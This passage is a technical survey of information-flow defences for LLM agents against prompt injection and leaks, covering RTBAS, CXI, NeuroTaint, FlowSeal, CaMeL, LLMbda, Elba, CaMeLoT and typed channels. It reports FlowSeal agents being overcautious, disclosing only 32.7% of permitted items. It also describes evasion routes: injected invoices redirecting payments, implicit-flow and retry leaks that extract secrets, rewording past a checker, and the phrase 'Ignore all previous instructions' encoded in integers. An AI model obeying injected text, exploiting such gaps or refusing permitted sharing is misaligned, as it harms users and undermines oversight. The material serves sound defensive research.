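| Agent conversations | Labels correctly improved, out of 20 that could be | 17 | 19 |

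On the news articles, 23% of the smaller model's improved labels and 19% of the larger model's left out a source the answer needed. In those cases the new answer may be worse, but its label is still valid. The first two tests were also easier than real use, because the harness searched for labels using the correct answer instead of the model's own output.

With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the method needs roughly one extra call to score the output and one to regenerate it. The number of extra calls rises quickly with more labels. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates 16 to 64 for a typical lattice with four to six levels.

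### Screening before the model responds

RTBAS replaces the search with a single prediction. Before each response, a screener marks the parts of the context that the response is likely to need. The harness joins their labels, redacts everything that is not allowed to flow into the result, and lets the model respond from what remains. If the resulting label forbids a tool call, the user has to approve the call.

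Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a separate language model that reads the context and lists the relevant parts. The other has the agent write a preliminary response, then uses attention scores from a small open model to measure how strongly each part of the context affects the prediction of that response. A small neural network uses these scores to classify each part as relevant or not, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

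Attention scores are a rough guide to influence. When GPT-4o ran the agent, 14% of the scores for inputs that mattered were below 0.2, as were most of the scores for irrelevant inputs. With Claude, the figure was 44%. As with regeneration, a wrong guess can spoil the response but cannot bring redacted text into it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. The policy did not cover one injection because it was in text labelled as the user's own. Without an attack, task completion fell by 10% with the model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks, agents completed only 22% and 33%, respectively, because many of those tasks require the agent to act on untrusted web pages. No screener can narrow a label when the task needs the untrusted text. Both screeners roughly doubled the running time and the number of tokens on banking tasks.

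A second test had 37 cases involving private data. Asking for approval at every call would have been unnecessary in 11 of them. The model screener asked unnecessarily in 3 cases and withheld data that the task needed in 4. The attention screener asked unnecessarily in 6 and withheld needed data in 4. The model screener's labels listed exactly the right kinds of private data for 70% of tool calls. The attention screener's labels did so for 57.3%, barely more than the 56.7% achieved by assuming that every secret flows into every call.

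Neither method would unblock the supplier's invoice, because the decision to pay depends on the email. If the user instead asked the assistant to pay the total on the purchase order, and the context included the supplier register, the model could produce `pay(1180, 4200)` from the trusted files alone.

### A separate check for each argument

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to individual arguments of a tool call. A coding agent may properly use the log from an automated software test to identify which file failed, but the log should not determine which tool the agent calls or whether a change is marked as approved. The paper's system, CXI, therefore records what may have influenced each sensitive argument and, separately, what may have influenced the decision to make the call. If text that an attacker could have written may have influenced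 an argument, CXI rejects the call unless trusted code has validated the value for that particular argument.

The strongest form of CXI generates each sensitive argument separately. Each prompt contains only trusted text and values already validated for that argument, and the model starts without any stored computation from earlier prompts. Ordinary code then assembles the call. In the invoice example, a validator could release account 1180 after finding it in the supplier register and refuse account 7702. The decision to pay would need its own check, such as code that compares the two totals.

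A method that takes less compute keeps the whole context and masks attention. While the model generates a sensitive argument, the software running it sets the attention scores for untrusted tokens to minus infinity, which gives those tokens no direct weight. But if a trusted sentence comes after the untrusted email, the model has already processed that sentence while attending to the email, so its internal representation of the sentence may carry information from the email. Santos-Grueiro treats masking as weaker evidence and does not claim that it excludes every influence. Masking is also impossible with commercial models whose internals are inaccessible, so for those CXI uses separate calls to read untrusted text and to write arguments.

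In 400 coding tasks, CXI allowed no unauthorised argument, effect or call. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the remaining runs, 73 produced output the harness could not parse, 61 did not get authorisation, and 35 acted with authorisation but failed the task. On AgentDojo, all 204 calls that passed the full set of checks were authorised.

These perfect scores mainly show that the gate refuses calls without the right records, so safety depends on the policy. An audit of policies covering 24 kinds of action and 149 arguments initially found 18 problems, including approvals that the policy accepted as free text. Preparing the attention masks took about 0.16 milliseconds per case, but requests to commercial models took 9 to 15 seconds on AgentDojo because reading and writing required separate calls.

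### Auditing influence afterwards

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, examines an agent's log after the run and does not block anything. It looks for untrusted sources behind each sensitive call, including sources that passed through memory in an earlier session. It first searches the call for a unique marker it added to the source text, then for overlapping wording, and then for similar meaning. To compare meaning, it converts both texts into vectors and normally reports a match if their similarity is at least 0.60. It also compares the call with short sections of the source, because one malicious sentence may barely affect the vector of a long page.

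If nothing matches, NeuroTaint uses a removal test, in which a judge model predicts whether the agent would still make the same call if the source were replaced with neutral text. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent to check, so the prediction adds a second source of error.

It also removes only one source at a time. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same instruction in two emails. Removing either email leaves the other in place, so neither appears to have any influence. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids the problem by removing every document that the new label excludes.

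The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of them with real influence from an untrusted source. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had reworded or carried through memory. FIDES missed 92 cases in the same test, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a tracker that followed the join rule would flag any sensitive call after an untrusted read, and so should miss very few. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question to the judge used 457 tokens.

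A method that misses 6.5% of cases may be acceptable for investigating an incident, but it is a poor basis for dropping a label, especially since nobody tested it against attacks written to evade these thresholds.

### Three runs in a hundred

Suppose a harness runs a payment agent 100 times with a supplier's email in its context and 100 times without it. Without the email, the agent always pays account 1180. With the email, the agent pays 1180 in 97 runs and the attacker's account, 7702, in the other 3. Removing the email therefore changes the action in 3% of runs.

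Quantitative information flow treats a computation as a channel and measures, in bits, how much the output reveals about the input. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses this theory to sort model calls into five levels, from calls whose output carries nothing from the input to calls that preserve the input completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with soft ones that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input.

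For the payment agent, let X be whether the email is present, with a probability of one half, and let Y be the account paid. If H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, the information that Y carries about X is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≈ 0.112 − 0.097 = 0.015 bits,

out of a possible 1 bit. If the email's presence were a secret, this would mean that an observer learns very little from a typical payment. As a measure of trust, the number is misleading. In the three runs that paid account 7702, the email determined where the money went.

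A harness might drop the untrusted label whenever removing the text changes no more than 5% of runs. An email that triggers a payment in 3% of runs would then lose its label. If each such email succeeds independently, 23 emails give the attacker an even chance of at least one payment, and 100 emails give a 95% chance. An attacker who keeps each email just below a threshold τ can expect almost nτ payments from n emails, so only a threshold of zero is safe against someone who can keep sending them.

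Sampling cannot establish that an input has no influence. If an email changes 3% of runs, about one in twenty samples of 100 runs will still show no change. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the harness would need about three million runs without a change. It would have to repeat the test for every new email, because the attacker chooses the wording.

Testing the actual output works better than averaging over possible outputs. The agent never pays 7702 without the email, so the harness would keep the untrusted label on that call. But this test can fail if the agent sometimes takes the harmful action without the email. Suppose it forwards a confidential file in 2% of runs without the email and in 5% with it. The test could then miss the email's influence because the agent can forward the file without it, even though the attacker has more than doubled how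 often that happens. Regenerating the response without the email brings the rate back to 2%.

### Checking text on its way out

Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, combines conservative tracking with an estimate. It protects private records from people who ask for them deceptively, but does not try to stop prompt injection. Ordinary code logs which protected records the agent has read and intercepts everything the agent sends or writes. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed output, and answers "safe" or "blocked".

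This checker does not receive the conversation, so the requester cannot argue with it. The code also calls it on every such write, even if the agent has mistaken a disclosure for routine work. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns "safe", so the guarantee depends on how often the checker makes that error.

The table shows the share of sensitive items leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The baseline is a defence that uses only a detailed prompt about consent.

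| Attack | Prompt only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request and the disclosure between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

With FlowSeal, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, completion fell to zero. When they allowed every unknown recipient, the leak rate for the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. Runs with FlowSeal averaged 57 model calls, compared with 47 without a defence. FlowSeal agents were also overcautious about permitted sharing. When the owner of the records was willing to consent, they disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, while agents with prompt-only consent rules disclosed 61% to 67%.

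The attacks targeted the agent's judgement and were not adapted to fool the checker. Shim and colleagues found that rewording sensitive facts or embedding them in longer sentences could get past the checker. They also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages, each of which looks harmless on its own.

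## Leaks through branches and retries, and proofs that rule them out

Labels can fail even in the parts of an agent that contain no language model. CaMeL's interpreter copies labels from one value to the next as it runs a plan, but a plan can also pass on information through which branch it takes. Several groups have tried to prove that labels catch every leak, which first requires an exact definition of a leak.

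### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard definition in 1982. A system has noninterference if changing its secret inputs cannot change anything that a public observer sees. Write x ∼ₙ y if the inputs x and y agree on everything whose label may flow to level n. A program P that always gives the same output for the same input has noninterference at level n if

x ∼ₙ y implies P(x) ∼ₙ P(y).

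The same formula describes integrity if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Changing an untrusted email then cannot change any trusted output. If payments count as trusted outputs, an assistant that takes the account number from an email violates noninterference, because a different email leads to a different payment.

### The assignment that never runs

An implicit flow passes information through the choice of branch, without copying a value. Suppose outsiders must not learn a user's bank balance, and a plan contains the line `if balance > 10000: send_email(outsider, "rich")`. The email contains nothing copied from the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above 10,000. CaMeL's strict mode gives everything inside a branch the label of the branch's condition, so the interpreter refuses to send the email.

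A slightly longer program still leaks the information. Fenton described this method in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found that it works against CaMeL.

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 10000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

| Line | Balance of 15,000 | Balance of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp = False` | Runs in a secret branch, so `tmp` becomes secret | Skipped, so `tmp` stays true and public |
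| `rich = False` | Skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | Runs in a public branch, so `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| `send_email` | Runs | Skipped |

`rich` ends up public in both runs and reveals whether the balance is high. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment to it runs, but with a balance of 15,000, the leak comes from an assignment the program skips.

One repair is to analyse the program's text in advance and label every variable that either branch might change. A tracker that works only while the program runs can stop the program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change a public variable. Austin and Flanagan introduced this rule in 2009. It would stop the program at `tmp = False` if the balance were 15,000, but let it finish if the balance were 5,000. Anyone who can see whether the program finished therefore learns one bit about the balance.

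### One bit per attempt

Most information flow systems accept this remaining leak, called the termination channel, because one bit per run is usually harmless. The leak can grow in CaMeL because the interpreter, which tracks labels, runs inside an ordinary Python loop that does not. When a plan fails, the loop prompts the privileged model for another one. The new attempt starts with clean labels, although it depends on what happened in the previous one.

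A series of attempts can therefore search for a secret, such as an account balance. The first plan might include a step that the policy blocks only if the balance is above 500,000. If the policy blocks it, the next plan tests 750,000, and otherwise it tests 250,000. Each attempt halves the range, so twenty attempts can find one balance among about a million. CaMeL censors the error messages that it returns to the model, but no theorem limits how much information still leaks. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler error in the tracking, where inserting an untrusted value into a string literal made the result trusted.

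An ordinary malicious email may not be able to exploit these gaps, because CaMeL's privileged model writes its plans without reading the email. An attacker would need another way to influence the plan, or a plan that already branches in the wrong place. No attack succeeded in the researchers' own runs of CaMeL with its policies on. But the main argument for tracking labels instead of training a model is that tracking should also stop attacks nobody has tried, which requires it to work for every plan.

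### The LLMbda calculus

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which the agent's whole loop runs under the tracker. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language whose programs consist of functions, with labels and four operations on a conversation with a language model:

- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation.
- `recv` samples the model's response and, if the response is code, can run it.
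- `fork` runs an expression in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The interpreter also keeps a label called pc, short for "program counter", for the data that determined the current branch. If the conversation has label c and a new prompt has label p, `send` works only if pc ⊑ c, and the conversation's label then becomes c ⊔ p. When the model responds with code, the interpreter sets pc to the conversation's label before running it, so nothing the code computes can have a less restrictive label than the conversation.

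The condition pc ⊑ c blocks Fenton's trick in a conversation. In one example, a program prompts the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program prompts the model to set x to true. It then prompts the model for x. The conversation serves as the variable `tmp`. The interpreter stops the program at the second prompt, because that prompt would write to a public conversation from a branch that depends on a secret.

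A program can build the dual-LLM pattern from these operations. To read the supplier's email, it takes the following steps:

1. `fork` makes a copy of the main conversation, which is trusted.
2. `clear` empties the copy.
3. `send` adds the email to the copy, which becomes untrusted.
4. `recv` returns the account number, 7702, with an untrusted label.
5. The fork ends. The interpreter discards the copy and restores the main conversation, which is still trusted. The program keeps the number and its label.

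The `pay` function can start by asserting that its arguments are trusted, which would stop this payment. CaMeL and FIDES build the separation between the two models into their architecture, but LLMbda lets a developer rearrange that separation, and the same theorem applies to the new program.

### Chance and unfinished runs

The simple definition of noninterference compares two outputs. An agent can give different outputs on two runs with identical inputs, so a definition for agents has to compare the probabilities of outputs. It also has to allow for runs that never produce a result because they loop forever or a check stops them.

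For one input, let μ(q) be the probability that a run finishes with a result that looks like q to a given observer. Let ν(q) be the same probability for a second input, which differs from the first only in data hidden from that observer. Either set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run does not finish. The condition, called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, is equivalent to

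Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1,

with the sum taken over all results q.

Suppose an agent answers an outsider's question. With one secret, it answers yes in 60% of runs and no in 30%, and the other 10% do not finish. With another secret, it answers yes in 50% and no in 40%, and again 10% do not finish. The higher yes rate is 0.6 and the higher no rate is 0.4, which add up to 1, so the agent passes. An agent that would otherwise answer yes 60% of the time and no 40% could produce both patterns if the secret affected only which runs failed to finish. If the second secret instead gave yes in 30% of runs and no in 60%, the sum would be 1.2 and the agent would fail.

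The condition also limits the leak. The sum of the larger values equals half of Σμ + Σν + Σ|μ − ν|, so if it is at most 1, then

½ Σ|μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (u + v),

where u and v are the chances that each run does not finish. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical, and no influence is small enough to ignore. The payment agent that paid 7702 in 3% of runs with an email present, and never without it, gives a sum of 1.03. It fails if those payments count as trusted outputs.

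### The theorem and its limits

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program meets this condition for every observer, as long as the program makes no deliberate exceptions. The theorem also covers programs that ask a model for code and then run it. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

The proof uses a second version of the language, which skips a computation and returns a dummy value once the computation's label exceeds what the observer may see. Skipping can only make a program more likely to finish, so this version reaches each visible result at least as often as the original. Its visible results don't depend on hidden data, so their probabilities are the same for both inputs. These probabilities are at least as large as both μ and ν, and they add up to at most 1, so the condition holds.

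The interpreter that calls the model is part of the Lean development. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's results have the probabilities the language defines, assuming that each response is an independent draw from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. Most agents have no such link between the proof and the program that runs.

The guarantee applies to one run, so the retry leak returns if a script outside LLMbda restarts the agent whenever a check stops it. The theorem also considers only how a run ends. A program could compare a secret number with 1, 2, 3 and so on, send a harmless email after each comparison, and get stuck when it finds a match. In LLMbda, the tools act on a simulated world inside the program, and a stuck run has no result for anyone to observe. In a real deployment, the emails would already have gone out, and their number would reveal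 the secret. The researchers acknowledge that they need a better model of outside data and tools.

A program may also mark untrusted data as trusted. The proof then still guarantees that secrets are protected, but it no longer rules out untrusted text determining a trusted action.

### LLMbda on banking tasks

Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, needs to retry when its model writes faulty code. If it retried on real data, the first email it read would make the conversation untrusted, and every later plan would be labelled untrusted too. Randori therefore tests its plan in a simulated environment, where tool results are safe to trust, and revises it until it works. It then runs the plan once on the real data.

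Garby and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each combination.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 281 of 432 | 2 of 432 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 274 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 257 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would not normally contain, so the label checks could matter mainly in the other 423. Both successful attacks were on a task in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

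CaMeL completed 32 and 34 of the 48 attack-free runs with its policies off, depending on the model, and 18 with them on. Randori's checks were always on and seem to reduce the number of completed runs little or not at all, but they enforce only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and Randori's plans may declare untrusted data trusted. When plans could not do this, Randori completed 30 runs with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points in each direction, which is too wide to establish that Randori does as well as CaMeL without policies.

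### Typechecking the agent's code

A practical disadvantage of LLMbda is that no model has been trained on it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses an existing language, Haskell, whose type system can restrict a program's actions as well as its data. Its system, Elba (TypeGuard in an earlier version), requires the model to answer with a Haskell program of a specified type. If the program has the wrong type, Elba returns the error to the model without running the program.

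In one application, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of the type `Trusted Bib`, and only the DBLP function can create them. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different type, so the type checker rejects a program that uses it to write an invented entry. In 100 tasks, none of Elba's 925 citations had wrong authors, years or identifiers. An ordinary agent with a search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

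The main theorem is that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. To prove it, the researchers replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, typechecks the answer and runs it. The result is an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls. The researchers treat the model as a fixed function and leave out randomness, which they consider irrelevant to the properties they study.

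This guarantee is only as strong as the Haskell library behind it. For information flow, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing library with its own soundness proofs. LIO keeps one label for a whole computation, raises it after each read and blocks forbidden writes while the program runs. A sub-agent can work in a separate computation, like a fork in LLMbda, and return a labelled result. The sub-agent can keep its tools, unlike the quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern, because its label limits how it may use them after reading untrusted text. The retry logic is also part of the Haskell program. Elba retries only after a type error, before the rejected code has made any tool calls.

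On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, the researchers tested Elba and CaMeL with four models.

| System | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Elba | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |
| CaMeL | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |

Elba took about three times as long. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against either system, even without policies, so the standard test could not show whether the policies helped. The researchers therefore simulated a model that always obeys injected instructions by removing a sub-agent's real task whenever it received the attacker's text, leaving only the injected instructions. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the injections then succeeded, depending on the model, compared with none of 2,940 with policies. That count excludes 29 runs in which the benchmark had treated a visit to a fixed web address as a successful attack. The policies also reduced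 the share of tasks completed in this test from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Checking every path through a plan

CaMeLoT, which checks a CaMeL plan before it runs, has rules in temporal logic, which describes how states follow one another. Nikolaou and colleagues write its payment rule as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "in every state on every path". Other rules can require an approval before an action, or require that the agent eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Noninterference cannot express the ticket rule. An agent that always opens one ticket and then stops, whatever its inputs, has noninterference but breaks the rule.

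The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test illustrates the difference between the two systems but doesn't measure how often it matters.

CaMeLoT's retries avoid CaMeL's leak because CaMeLoT rejects plans before any tool runs, so a rejection cannot depend on the contents of an email or file.

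CaMeLoT does not close the gap at branches. It follows both sides of a branch but ignores the condition, so a value's label depends only on the values used to compute it. In Fenton's program, `rich` receives only constants, so under these rules it would count as trusted on every path. CaMeLoT also leaves most secrecy rules to CaMeL, because who will be able to read a file cannot be determined from the plan. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects. Excluding the AgentDojo tasks where both systems simply let a faulty plan through, the two made the same decision on 59 of the remaining 75.

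### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Some useful agents are designed to violate noninterference. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. This discloses private data, so the assistant fails a definition that forbids all disclosure, even when no one is attacking.

His alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same harness, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two possible secrets, the following holds:

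- if some message from the attacker makes the real agent reveal which secret it has, then some message, possibly a different one, makes the reference agent reveal it too.

He applied this definition to 25 small agents and checked the proofs with the program Isabelle. The table gives some of the results.

| Agent and attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Summarises an email, which tells it to put an account number in a web address and open it | Leaks |
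| The same agent, but it loses its web tool when it reads the email | Secure |
| Sends its calendar to anyone requesting a meeting; an injection makes it do so without a request | Secure |
| The same agent also holds a password reset code, which the injection asks for | Leaks |
| Has two models, and its harness refuses to send values tagged as private | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
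| The same design, but the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |

In the last case, the attacker's text can make the quarantined model base its answer on the user's private notes. The plan then sends 1 or 0 depending on that answer. Both are public constants, so every message passes the tag check even though it reveals something about the notes. This leak doesn't require Fenton's skipped assignment, because the tags ignore the condition. The tags represent CaMeL's normal mode, and Dongol leaves the strict mode to future work.

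A general theorem covers the agent that loses its web tool. If, once the agent reads any untrusted text, the harness permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on secrets or on the harness's decisions, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A plan that needs one of the revoked tools after reading an email can no longer finish. The definition of relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Under the same definition, a harness that refuses every call is perfectly secure.

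The definition can also accept a serious leak. For example, an agent might be meant to tell outsiders only whether their guess at a PIN is right, but an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two PINs, a suitable guess would have told them apart even without the injection. Dongol offers a stricter version, which fixes the reference agent's messages without regard to the secret and rejects this agent. Neither version covers attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as the fraudulent invoice payment.

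### What developers still have to get right

A proof about the harness takes the policy as given. If a developer marks the inbox as trusted, LLMbda's interpreter can pay account 7702 without violating its theorem. It can also do so if the inbox is labeled correctly but the developer forgets the check in `pay`.

The proofs do not guarantee that a model's answers are correct. If a quarantined model misreads a total of 4,200 euros as 42,000, the number it returns is wrong even though its label is correct. Elba can guarantee that a bibliography entry comes from DBLP, but not that the paper is relevant. In Nikolaou and colleagues' AgentDojo test, which included no attacks, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the plan satisfied the policies but did not do what the user had asked.

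## Typed values as the only channel between models

A program that makes a system call can pass the kernel only a few values of fixed size, but models usually pass each other free text, which can carry malicious instructions. Designs such as the dual-LLM pattern avoid this danger by hiding from the privileged model nearly everything the quarantined model has read. However, an agent that learns nothing about a product's reviews can't take them into account when it shops. As a compromise, the harness can let the quarantined model answer in a few fixed types, such as integers or items from a list, and show those answers to the privileged model.

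### The four permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed this idea into a general design. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only these types:

- integers
- decimals
- booleans (true or false)
- items from a list of strings that the application's designer has vetted in advance

An answer can combine several such values. Free text stays in variables that the privileged model does not read, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The design enforces the format with structured outputs, a feature of most commercial model services that makes a model's answer fit a given schema.

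The designer must also limit the length of lists. Computers store text as numbers, so a long list of integers could spell out a sentence, which the privileged model might decode and obey. A single integer of unlimited size poses the same problem, and the general definition sets no limit. For example, "Ignore all previous instructions" has 32 characters, so at one byte per character it fits into four 64-bit integers or one 77-digit integer. A designer should therefore give every number a range, as the researchers did for the review scores in their shopping agent.

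### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the defence.

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a user's request in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. Strangers write the reviews. In the defended version, the quarantined agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack is an instruction in one review to leave the product's page.

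The calendar agent exchanges emails with another person until they agree on a meeting time. The quarantined agent reads the emails and returns a list of suggested times from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The meeting's description goes into the calendar in an unread variable. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's private calendar entries.

The bug-fixing agent needs a more elaborate exchange, because anyone can file a bug report.

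1. The quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 kinds of bug, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of relevant code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
2. A planner that has not read the report examines a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in prose.
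3. A judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the quarantined agent's answer and the chosen plan, and repairs a clean copy.

The privileged agent reads prose here, but the prose comes from a model that was never given the report. In the attack, the report contained an instruction for the agent to create an unrelated file.

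| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates follow from the design, since the attacker's sentences could not reach the privileged agent. The completion rates are more informative. The defence did not lower the scheduling agent's rate, because a list of times is nearly all that agent needs. The shopping result is weaker evidence, because WebShop scores only whether the purchase matches the request. An agent could have done just as well by ignoring the reviews, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o because WebShop has none.

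Bug fixing had the largest drop, with successful repairs falling from 123 to 81 out of 180. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in bug reports. They had already removed 65 feature requests from the benchmark, and those would probably have been even harder to express as line numbers. Finding a suitable schema also took considerable testing.

Two parts of these agents depend on protections other than types. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page as text, including a description that an untrusted seller could have written. The quarantined bug-fixing agent can run shell commands, so its container has to keep it from doing harm.

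### Capacity in bits

A value chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits of information. This gives a rough measure of how much an attacker could communicate through each type.

| Value | Possibilities | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice among three repair plans | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 11² = 121 | 6.9 bits |
| One code region, with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each | 2³⁵ | 35 bits |
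| 64-bit integer | 2⁶⁴ | 64 bits |
| String of 1,000 characters from 95 symbols | 95¹⁰⁰⁰ | 6,570 bits |

In a repository of that size, a bug-fixing answer with five code regions carries about 182 bits, less than 3% of the capacity of a 1,000-character report. The privileged agent can learn from it where to look, but not what the program should have done.

Many small answers can together carry a lot of information. Twenty booleans, for example, can select among about a million courses of action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* when they adapted FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking agent, to work on a screen. They let the planner see booleans, but with unlimited questions it could eventually learn everything hidden from it, so they limited each run to 70 function calls and each stored value to five uses.

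*Trident* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit budget. Its harness charges one bit for a yes-or-no answer, log₂ k for a choice among k categories, and log₂(N + 1) for a count from 0 to N. A second budget covers success and failure messages, at one bit each, because a refused call can also tell the planner something about hidden data. If the budgets are β and σ bits, and the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all random choices stay the same, an attacker can cause at most

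2^(β + σ)

different observable runs. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. With ten bits in total, the attacker has at most 1,024 runs to choose from.

The bound counts the possible runs but does not measure the harm in any of them. One bit may decide whether the agent deletes a file. *Trident* therefore also checks every tool call against a policy.

Other designs fix the possible replies in advance. In *PerMIT* (2026), a system for agent memory, the privileged model can receive acknowledgements, failure notices, accept-or-reject decisions and names of stored items. The only readable text it receives is the exact content of trusted memory blocks. *ChannelGuard* (2026) limits the gate between its models to log₂ 3 bits, enough to pick one of three options.

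### FIDES's exemption for small values

Costa and colleagues include types in FIDES's labels. They order the types by capacity,

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

where an enum is a choice from a fixed list. A policy can then make an exception for an untrusted boolean while still refusing untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The quarantined model returns a boolean, and the planner inspects it to decide whether to create the entry. Normally, inspecting an untrusted value would make the context untrusted and block the calendar tool. The exemption lets the agent continue because the emails have contributed only one bit to the decision.

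That limit covers the agent's decision to create a calendar entry, but not the entry's contents. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the agent passes them to the calendar without reading them, so a false email could still put the wrong people in the meeting.

Costa and colleagues did not include constrained outputs in their evaluation, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. The benefits and risks of the exemption are therefore unmeasured.

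Garby and colleagues object that the exemption is hard to audit. When a policy admits a small value, nobody can tell from that run whether it was a harmless exception or a leak. For example, one boolean might record whether a confidential email mentions a meeting, and another whether it mentions a planned takeover. Both have the same type and could have the same secrecy label, so a policy that exempts secret booleans would release either.

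The LLMbda language requires an explicit `endorse` expression wherever a program marks untrusted data as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of n categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject of a reply. An attacker can influence at most log₂ n bits of the subject. A reviewer can find the endorsement in the code and judge whether it is acceptable. This review is harder for Randori, a banking agent by the same researchers, because a model writes the endorsements into each new plan.

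### Valid but false

The false account number in the invoice example, 7702, is as valid an integer as the correct one. Four digits carry about 13 bits, roughly as much as two characters of text, which is far too little for an instruction but enough to redirect the payment to a thief.

Code can check from a value's format alone that it cannot carry an instruction. To check whether the value is true, the harness needs another source, such as the finance department's supplier register. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misinformation from their threat model, and it could mislead all three of their agents. For instance, a false bug report could point the bug-fixing agent to a working security check and classify that check as faulty logic. The agent might then weaken the check.

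Review scores have the same weakness, although the median offers some protection. If the scores are 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, replacing a 9 with a 0 lowers the median only from 9 to 8. But anyone who writes more than half of the reviews can set the median. The relevance score doesn't solve this, because the quarantined model bases it on the same reviews.

A designer can reduce the risk by letting the quarantined model choose only among records that someone has already verified. In an example from *Trident*, a caterer's email contains an invoice and new bank details. The quarantined model may identify which of three approved vendors sent the invoice, a choice that carries 1.6 bits. The harness then takes the account number from that vendor's record, so the bank details in the email have no effect.

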